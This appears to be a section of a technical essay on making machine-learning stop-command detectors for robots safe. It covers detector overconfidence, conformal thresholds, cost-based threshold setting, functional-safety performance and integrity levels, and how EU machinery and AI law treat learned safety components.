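All these thresholds depend on the detector's probabilities being right, but speech recognisers tend to become overconfident in loud noise. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, tested a medium-sized version of Whisper on recorded sentences mixed with noise and measured how often it produced a wrong word or part of a word with a confidence of at least 0.7. The rate was 5.0% when the speech was 5 to 10 decibels stronger than the noise, and 22.4% when it was 15 to 18 decibels weaker. A recogniser could therefore transcribe "stop" as "shop" with high confidence, leaving almost no probability for the command.

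Whisper made many more mistakes once the noise was louder than the speech, but its confidence stayed fairly well calibrated until the noise was 5 to 10 decibels louder. Huo and colleagues also trained a correction on loud noise, which reduced confident mistakes from 22.4% to 10.2% in the loudest conditions. But when the noise was no more than 5 decibels louder than the speech, the correction doubled the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 3.8 to 7.6 percentage points.

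Systems that identify objects in camera images can also be overconfident about unfamiliar ones. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained image classifiers on broad categories and tested them on new kinds of object within those categories, such as other breeds of dog. On most of the image collections, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 percentage points, but confidence fell by only 7 to 16. One classifier's accuracy fell from 91% to 61%, while its average confidence fell from 93% to 82%. Recalibrating on familiar kinds of object reduced the gap but didn't close it.

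Su and colleagues degraded familiar images until accuracy fell as much as it had for new kinds of object. Confidence fell by an average of 17 points for the degraded images and 10 for the new objects. A robot's confidence score might therefore drop suitably in fog but stay high when the robot misreads an unfamiliar stop gesture. Accuracy fell by only 7 to 13 points on a collection whose training data included thousands of species, which suggests training a gesture detector on many different ways of signalling "stop".

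*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research by Wiles and colleagues in which larger models and training sets tended to improve calibration in unfamiliar conditions. But *CALIBER* (2026), which trains language models to give accurate confidence, still found gaps between confidence and accuracy on unfamiliar questions.

Data from the place where the robot will work helps more than data from elsewhere. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested corrections to the confidence of language models that grade answers. A correction fitted to one kind of task did harm in 34% of transfers to another, compared with 9% for one fitted to 16 labelled examples of the new task. They also prove that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee good calibration in a new setting from unlabelled data alone. For a stop detector, this means recording real commands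 in the room where people will use it.

A robot may also need a separate confidence correction for each channel. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) found that models that turn images and instructions directly into movements for simulated robots were too confident about some components of movement and not confident enough about others. Voice, gesture and road-sign detectors differ from each other at least as much as those components do, so a designer shouldn't assume that 8% means the same thing in all three.

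### Confidence and danger

Even a perfectly calibrated probability measures only how likely a signal is to be real, not how much harm would follow from ignoring it. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a four-legged robot that shares its camera view with a small robot car. Over 65 seconds of recordings, the confidence of the robot's detections explained 9% of the variation in its risk score, while the distance to the nearest obstacle explained 37%.

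Higher confidence went with higher risk, because the system detected people most confidently and at the closest range. Confidence averaged 0.87 for people at 0.9 metres and 0.61 for cabinets at a similar distance. A safety margin that shrank as confidence rose would have been smallest around people.

The 37% isn't a reliable measure of real danger, because the risk score is the system's own, nobody was hurt, and the 1,953 decisions came from consecutive video frames that were often nearly identical. But the distinction is sound, and it fits into the cost rule because the costs can change with the robot's distance and speed. If a person is far enough away that continuing or slowing would do a tenth of the harm assumed in the example, the robot slows above 1.1% and stops above 47%, instead of 0.11% and 8.3%.

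Using distance to lower the thresholds is safer than using it to raise them. A person across the room may be shouting "stop" because of something the robot hasn't detected, such as a child behind it. Dwedar and colleagues were similarly cautious about missing information. Their system treated the 9% of detections without a usable confidence value as maximally uncertain and kept those obstacles on its map.

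### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction can be used to set a threshold even when the detector's probabilities are badly calibrated. To limit missed stops to 1%, an engineer could record 999 real stop commands, run the detector on them and set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. If the next command comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 scores. The chance that it falls below the threshold and is missed is therefore 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

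The engineer needs at least 99 recordings to support a 1% limit, and with exactly 99 the threshold goes at the lowest score. But the guarantee is an average over all the sets of recordings the engineer might have made. With 99 recordings, there is about a 5% chance that the true miss rate is above 3%. More recordings reduce that chance.

The guarantee also doesn't limit false stops. To miss only 1% of commands in a quiet room, the detector from the first section needs its threshold lowered to 0.67, at which noise would cause about 900 false stops an hour. A result like this can show that a detector is too poor for the job, but conformal prediction doesn't improve the detector itself.

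To limit missed stops, the engineer has to calibrate the threshold on stop commands separately. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) sets its thresholds using only recordings of a robot working normally, which limits false alarms but not missed failures. A guarantee that covers all inputs together doesn't solve this problem for rare events, because, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) points out, it may not hold for any particular class. If one window in 10,000 contains a stop command, a detector that misses every command is still right 99.99% of the time.

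The method's main weakness is that it assumes new commands come from the same conditions as the recorded ones. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that this assumption often fails, and that the method can then fail to meet its target. In the worked example, the miss rate at the 1% threshold rises to 9% when somebody switches on the vacuum cleaner.

The guarantee weakens gradually as conditions change. *C-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, shows that the error rate can rise by no more than the total variation distance between the old and new conditions, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. For the quiet and loud rooms, this distance is 38 percentage points, so the bound allows a miss rate of up to 39%. The actual rate is 9%, so the bound holds but is too loose to be reassuring.

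A robot can also change the conditions itself. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that updating robots' safety margins changes how they behave, and therefore the data the guarantee depends on. Slowing an arm, for instance, makes its motors quieter, and people may speak more softly to a robot that stops readily. Methods that compensate for changed conditions have drawbacks too. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) proposes one that recovers some of the lost reliability by giving less specific answers, which for a stop detector would mean more false stops.

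A conformal threshold can still work where its guarantee no longer applies. In Derner's tests outside the household setting, a conformal rule based on the ten votes did about as well as CATWAY, with average costs of 0.053 in the new settings and 0.105 on TRUST-NAV. Nothing guaranteed that result in advance, so the method still needs to be tested in each new place.

### Who decides what an injury costs?

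The costs in these calculations are judgements. One person may think an injury is 100 times as bad as a spilled drink, and another may say 10,000 times. Derner found that the exact figures mattered little to CATWAY. When he varied the cost of executing an unsafe instruction from 5 to 100, CATWAY's average cost in the new settings stayed between 0.050 and 0.091. When the evidence is strong, the best action is usually the same over a wide range of costs.

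Evidence for a stop command is often weak, so it matters more how bad a missed stop is judged to be. If continuing and slowing after a real command are both rated ten times as bad, the threshold for a full stop falls from 8.3% to 0.9%. In the quiet-room example, the share of commands that bring the robot to a full stop then rises from 22% to 50%.

But a designer can't avoid this judgement by choosing a round number such as 0.9, because any threshold on a true probability implies a cost ratio. Writing the costs down at least lets patients, operators and engineers dispute them before anyone gets hurt.

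This reply doesn't help with very small probabilities, because they are hard to check. To test whether signals rated at 0.11% really are commands that often, a tester would need about 14,400 such signals to find 16 real commands, and the estimate could still be wrong by roughly half. If the score isn't a true probability, we also don't know what cost ratio a threshold implies.

A designer can avoid estimating the probability of each signal by measuring how often the whole detector makes each mistake. The average penalty per hour is

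commands per hour × (share ignored × 1,000 + share only slowed × 100) + false slowdowns per hour × 1 + false stops per hour × 10.

The designer can try different pairs of thresholds on recordings of commands and of ordinary noise, and keep the pair with the lowest total. This still requires an estimate of how often people give commands, and recordings that resemble real use. The robot can at least check whether the noise level matches. If the recordings cover noise up to 70 decibels and the microphone measures 80, the error rates no longer apply, and the robot should slow down until the room is quieter.

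## What standards and law require of a stop that depends on machine learning

Safety standards limit how often a function that protects people may fail, however annoying its false stops are. Engineers call this approach functional safety. It leaves designers less freedom than setting thresholds by their own judgment of how bad a missed stop is compared with a false one.

A safety function is a function whose failure would increase the risk to people, such as stopping a robot arm when somebody walks into its cell. Engineers rate the danger, use the rating to set a limit on dangerous failures, and design the whole chain from sensor to brake to meet it. A failure is dangerous if the robot keeps moving when it should stop. A false stop usually counts as a safe failure, which the limit doesn't cover.

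### Performance levels and integrity levels

ISO 13849-1, the main standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, bases the required performance level on the severity of the possible injury, exposure to the danger, and the chance of avoiding it. A function needs level e, the strictest of five, if the injury could be irreversible, somebody is exposed to the danger often or for long periods, and that person could not realistically avoid it. If the worst injury would be slight and the other two conditions stay the same, the function needs level c.

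IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems in any industry, uses safety integrity levels (SILs) instead. The two scales match up as follows:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Matching integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | None |
| b | 3 to 10 | SIL 1 |
| c | 1 to 3 | SIL 1 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | SIL 2 |
| e | Below 0.1 | SIL 3 |

SIL 4, for rates below 0.01, has no matching performance level.

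A million hours is about 114 years, so engineers calculate these rates instead of waiting for failures. As Ding and colleagues explain, the calculation combines the circuit's redundancy, the average time before a part fails dangerously, the share of such faults that automatic checks detect, and the precautions against failures with a shared cause. The target therefore determines much of the design. A single channel with no automatic checks can reach level c at most, however good its parts are.

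Ding and colleagues quote a worked example from Siemens for a conventional emergency stop. The button has about 0.0009 dangerous failures per million hours, and the safety controller, including its input and output modules, has 0.005. Together they have one dangerous failure in roughly 170 million hours.

ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, requires a protective stop function and an independent emergency stop. The 2011 edition required performance level d by default, with a structure in which no single fault disables the function. The 2025 edition sets requirements for individual safety functions, with less strict ones for small, slow, weak robots, but level d is still the usual target for larger robots.

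### From missed commands to failures per hour

Suppose that a recogniser misses 1% of stop commands and that somebody needs it once a day. The rate of dangerous failures is

0.01 × 1/24 ≈ 0.0004 per hour,

or about 417 per million hours. That is over 400 times the upper limit for level d and four times the limit for level a. It is also about 70,000 times the rate for the button and controller in the Siemens example.

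The comparison is rough, because a button whose contacts have welded together fails at every press until somebody replaces it, while a recogniser may miss one command and recognise the next. But if people notice the fault the first time the button fails, each hardware failure also causes about one missed stop, so the two rates are comparable.

The more often people need the stop, the fewer commands the recogniser may miss:

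| How often someone needs the stop | Limit for level a | Limit for level d | Limit for level e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once an hour | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Once a day | 1 in 420 | 1 in 42,000 | 1 in 420,000 |
| Once a week | 1 in 60 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 60,000 |

By the formula used earlier for spoken stops, supporting the middle figure would take about 125,000 trials without a miss.

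The conversion is not useful when people need the stop very rarely. If they need it once a year, level a would allow the recogniser to miss 88% of commands. IEC 61508 therefore has a second scale for functions needed no more than once a year, based on how often the function fails when needed. SIL 1 allows failure on up to 10% of demands, SIL 2 up to 1%, SIL 3 up to 0.1% and SIL 4 up to 0.01%.

It is easy to use the wrong reliability scale. Sun and colleagues, for example, judged their humanoid's stop monitor reliable enough for demanding industrial use because it recognised more than 99% of unsafe moments. A 1% failure rate fits SIL 2 on the scale for rare demands. That scale is wrong here because stopping was often unsafe in their simulation, so a working robot would need the monitor all day.

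### Misses with every part working

The failure rates in these standards describe hardware that wears out or breaks at random. Programming errors have no such rate, so for software the standards require careful specification, review and testing instead. A recogniser that takes "stop" for noise fits neither category well, because the microphone and processor may be working and the code may do what its programmers intended. Nobody can check a trained network line by line against a specification of how "stop" sounds, because no such specification exists.

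ISO 21448, published in 2022 for road vehicles, covers this kind of failure, in which a system is dangerous even though nothing has broken. The standard's term for this subject is "safety of the intended functionality". It defines a triggering condition as something in the surroundings or in people's behaviour that exposes a weakness in the design. One triggering condition for Uber's test car was a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk.

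The standard divides situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. For known hazardous situations, the developer analyses each triggering condition, estimates the risk, and changes the design or restricts its use. Finding unknown hazardous situations takes long trials in realistic, varied conditions. The developer must also state in advance how much remaining risk is acceptable.

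For a home robot arm, the known conditions might look like this:

| Condition | Share of commands | Missed in this condition | Contribution to the overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet room, normal voice | 90% | 0.2% | 0.18% |
| Vacuum cleaner or television on | 8% | 5% | 0.40% |
| Hoarse or whispered command | 2% | 20% | 0.40% |
| All commands | 100% | | 0.98% |

The overall rate is close to the 1% in the earlier example, but four-fifths of the misses come from a tenth of the commands. The developer could make the arm move more slowly in loud noise and give users with weak voices a switch. Even if these measures removed every miss in the two difficult conditions, the quiet-room misses would still amount to 75 dangerous failures per million hours, which meets level a but no stricter level.

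Unknown conditions are harder to count, but the Good-Turing method gives a rough estimate. Suppose the developer records 5,000 commands in people's homes and finds the cause of every miss. If ten of the causes occur exactly once each, the chance that the next command will be missed for a new reason is about 10/5,000, or 0.2%. With one command a day, that adds 83 dangerous failures per million hours. The estimate holds only for homes like those in the trial.

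A robot manufacturer can borrow this method, but ISO wrote the standard for cars, and following it doesn't give a robot a performance level.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

The main international document on this subject is technical report TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, January 2024). It covers AI that performs a safety function, conventional functions that keep AI-controlled equipment safe, and AI that engineers use to design safety functions. A technical report contains guidance, not requirements, so a manufacturer can't claim to comply with it.

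The report sorts AI technologies into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class. They are not enough for the second, but developers can identify additional methods that would make up the difference. Nobody can yet identify such methods for the third. A small detector for one word, with a narrow task and plenty of test data, is easier to place in the second class than a language model that decides whether "stop" was meant seriously.

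A three-part technical specification, TS 22440, is due to succeed TR 5469, which was still the current document in August 2026. The first part covers requirements, and ISO/IEC registered it as a project in May 2024. The second gives guidance, according to *New Work Item Proposal*, a notice from the British standards body BSI. The third contains examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record. BSI describes a scope that includes specific details on machine learning and on how security threats can affect safety.

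Standards have a separate gap for robots that need active control to stay upright. ISO has been drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots of this kind, but in August 2026 Ding and colleagues still found no dedicated safety standard for industrial humanoids. They point out that ISO 10218 assumes a robot is safe once it has stopped or lost power. Research may not fill the gap quickly, since Sárosi's review of 121 studies, *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), found that most concentrated on physical safety and fewer addressed standards.

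### The EU Machinery Regulation

Standards are mostly voluntary, but laws such as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) are binding. This regulation, usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, a directive from 2006 governs new machines. The regulation excludes cars, including Waymo's, and many household appliances.

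Under the regulation, once someone has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping. A language model that transcribes "stop" and then carries on with its task seems to break this rule. It is less clear whether the rule applies when the recogniser never detects the word. A manufacturer could argue that the control system received no command, while the person who shouted would say she had given one. The regulation doesn't settle this, although its general duty to prevent hazardous situations still applies.

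Manufacturers must also prevent operators and the machine itself from changing settings in ways that could lead to a hazard. A confidence threshold is such a setting if people depend on the detector, so a manufacturer would have to lock the threshold for "stop", or at least limit how far an owner could raise it to get rid of false stops. The rule would also prohibit a detector that gradually raised its own threshold after each false stop.

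A spoken "stop" can't be the emergency stop that the regulation requires on most machines, because an emergency stop has to be a clearly visible device that stays engaged until somebody releases it. If a detector serves as a protective device, the moving parts must stop when any of the detector's components fails or is missing, so the arm would have to stop if the microphone were unplugged.

The regulation also requires manufacturers, where relevant, to adapt machines with evolving behaviour so that they respond to people appropriately, for instance through words or gestures, and communicate their planned actions to operators. The control systems of these machines must record data on software-based safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep each record for a year. Such a log would help an investigator examine a case where a robot recognised "stop" and ignored it, but it might omit a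 command that a speech detector had discarded before it could be recognised.

### What counts as "self-evolving"

Manufacturers assess most machines themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories that an outside body must assess. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Another is machines with such systems built in.

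The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", and most speech detectors stop learning before they go on sale. On a narrow reading, such a detector isn't self-evolving because its behaviour no longer changes. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, support this reading because they refer to machines that can learn new actions and to risks from behaviour that is intended to evolve during a product's life.

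Intertek (2025), a product certification company, argues for a broader reading, in which the evolution happens during training and appears in operation. Most components based on machine learning would then need outside assessment. Intertek would gain business from this reading, but its main point about risk is sound. A frozen detector is as hard to inspect as one that keeps learning, and it can fail as badly in a room unlike those in its training data.

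The narrow reading fits the law's wording better, since "self-evolving" would be an odd description of software that never changes. But under that reading, a manufacturer could sell a frozen stop detector without any outsider testing how many commands it misses. The European Commission's guide to the regulation may settle the question, but IBF Solutions, a consultancy, says the published chapters are drafts that could still change.

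### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" systems, some of which are safety components in other products. Those requirements were due to apply to such products from August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028.

It also moved machinery out of the group of products to which the high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by the same date. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an analysis from a French body on occupational risks, stresses that machinery will still face requirements, but that their effect depends on what the Commission writes. Medical devices stay in the original group, so the AI Act could apply directly to an assistive arm sold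 as a medical device.

Two of the requirements matter most for stop commands. People overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. For a stop detector, the useful figure is the share of stop commands missed in specified conditions, not overall accuracy.

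The 2026 amendments also changed the definition of a safety component. It now covers a component whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and one whose failure would endanger them. Functions intended only for convenience or user assistance don't count as safety functions. A company might therefore market its voice stop as a convenience and argue that the red button is the real safeguard. That argument is reasonable for a factory arm with a button within reach, but much weaker for an arm whose user can't press one, because a missed "stop" would endanger the user however the company marketed the feature.

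Even a safety component is high-risk only if the law requires outside assessment of the product. This requirement counts even when a manufacturer can avoid the assessment by following approved standards. The UK's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) concludes that machinery outside the Machinery Regulation's special lists isn't high-risk, and that few machines currently are. The meaning of "self-evolving" may therefore affect both outside assessment and high-risk status. If a frozen stop detector falls outside that category and every other one on the lists, neither compulsory outside assessment nor the high-risk requirements apply to it.

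### Can a learned detector carry a safety function?

The cautious approach is to let a learned detector supplement a conventional stop but give it no credit in the safety calculation. Ding and colleagues do this with their humanoid. A lidar-based system stops the robot near obstacles, but they exclude it from the safety argument because they haven't established its performance level, diagnostic coverage or independence. The light curtain and emergency stop must provide the protection on their own.

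Supporters of this position accept evidence such as failure rates for certified parts, circuits that reveal their own faults, and calculations that an assessor can repeat. They don't accept a high test score alone, since the detector may perform worse in a different room. They seem to give up little by this, because the detector can still stop the robot whenever it works.

If shouting has stopped the robot every day for a year, a worker in trouble will probably shout first, whatever the safety calculation assumes, and reach for the button only when the robot keeps moving. If the worker waits two seconds to see whether the shout has worked, an arm moving at 25 centimetres a second travels half a metre. Training and a button close at hand reduce this problem, but they do little for someone who can't operate a button. That person may need a head switch, or a robot arm too slow and weak to cause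 injury.

The opposing view is that a learned detector can perform a safety function if its developer limits where it may be used, monitors whether it stays within those limits, and tests it thoroughly. EU law allows this in principle, since it requires outside assessment of learning safety components, which would make little sense if none could pass. TR 5469 also covers AI inside a safety function. The evidence for such a detector is largely statistical: miss rates for commands recorded in the stated conditions, tests of the monitor, and records from robots in use.

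Monitoring can greatly reduce the rate of dangerous failures. Suppose the detector misses 1% of commands, always in loud noise, and a sound-level meter detects 99% of these situations in time to slow the arm to a harmless speed. Then only one command in 10,000 is missed with the arm at full speed. With one command a day, that is about four dangerous failures per million hours, which is level b. To reach level d, the meter would have to detect about 99.8% of the situations. A sound-level meter is simple enough for engineers to duplicate and check by conventional methods, but they would also have to assess the part that limits the speed.

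The weak point is the word "always". If 0.2% of commands fail for unforeseen reasons, as in the Good–Turing example, the meter won't help with those failures, and the system can't do better than level a. Records from use could reveal the missing causes. A thousand arms, each receiving one command a day, would produce records of 125,000 commands in about four months. But somebody has to find the misses, including those that leave no trace in the log. A software update can also make the earlier evidence out of date, as Waymo's August 2025 release showed.

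None of the voice-controlled arms described earlier comes with evidence on this scale, so the cautious position is right for them for now. Developers could gather the necessary evidence over several years for a one-word detector that works at close range, with a monitored microphone and a fixed software version. The target can also fall from level e to level c if conventional speed and force limits reduce the worst injury from irreversible to slight. With one command a day, the detector could then miss one command in 14,000 instead of one in 420,000.
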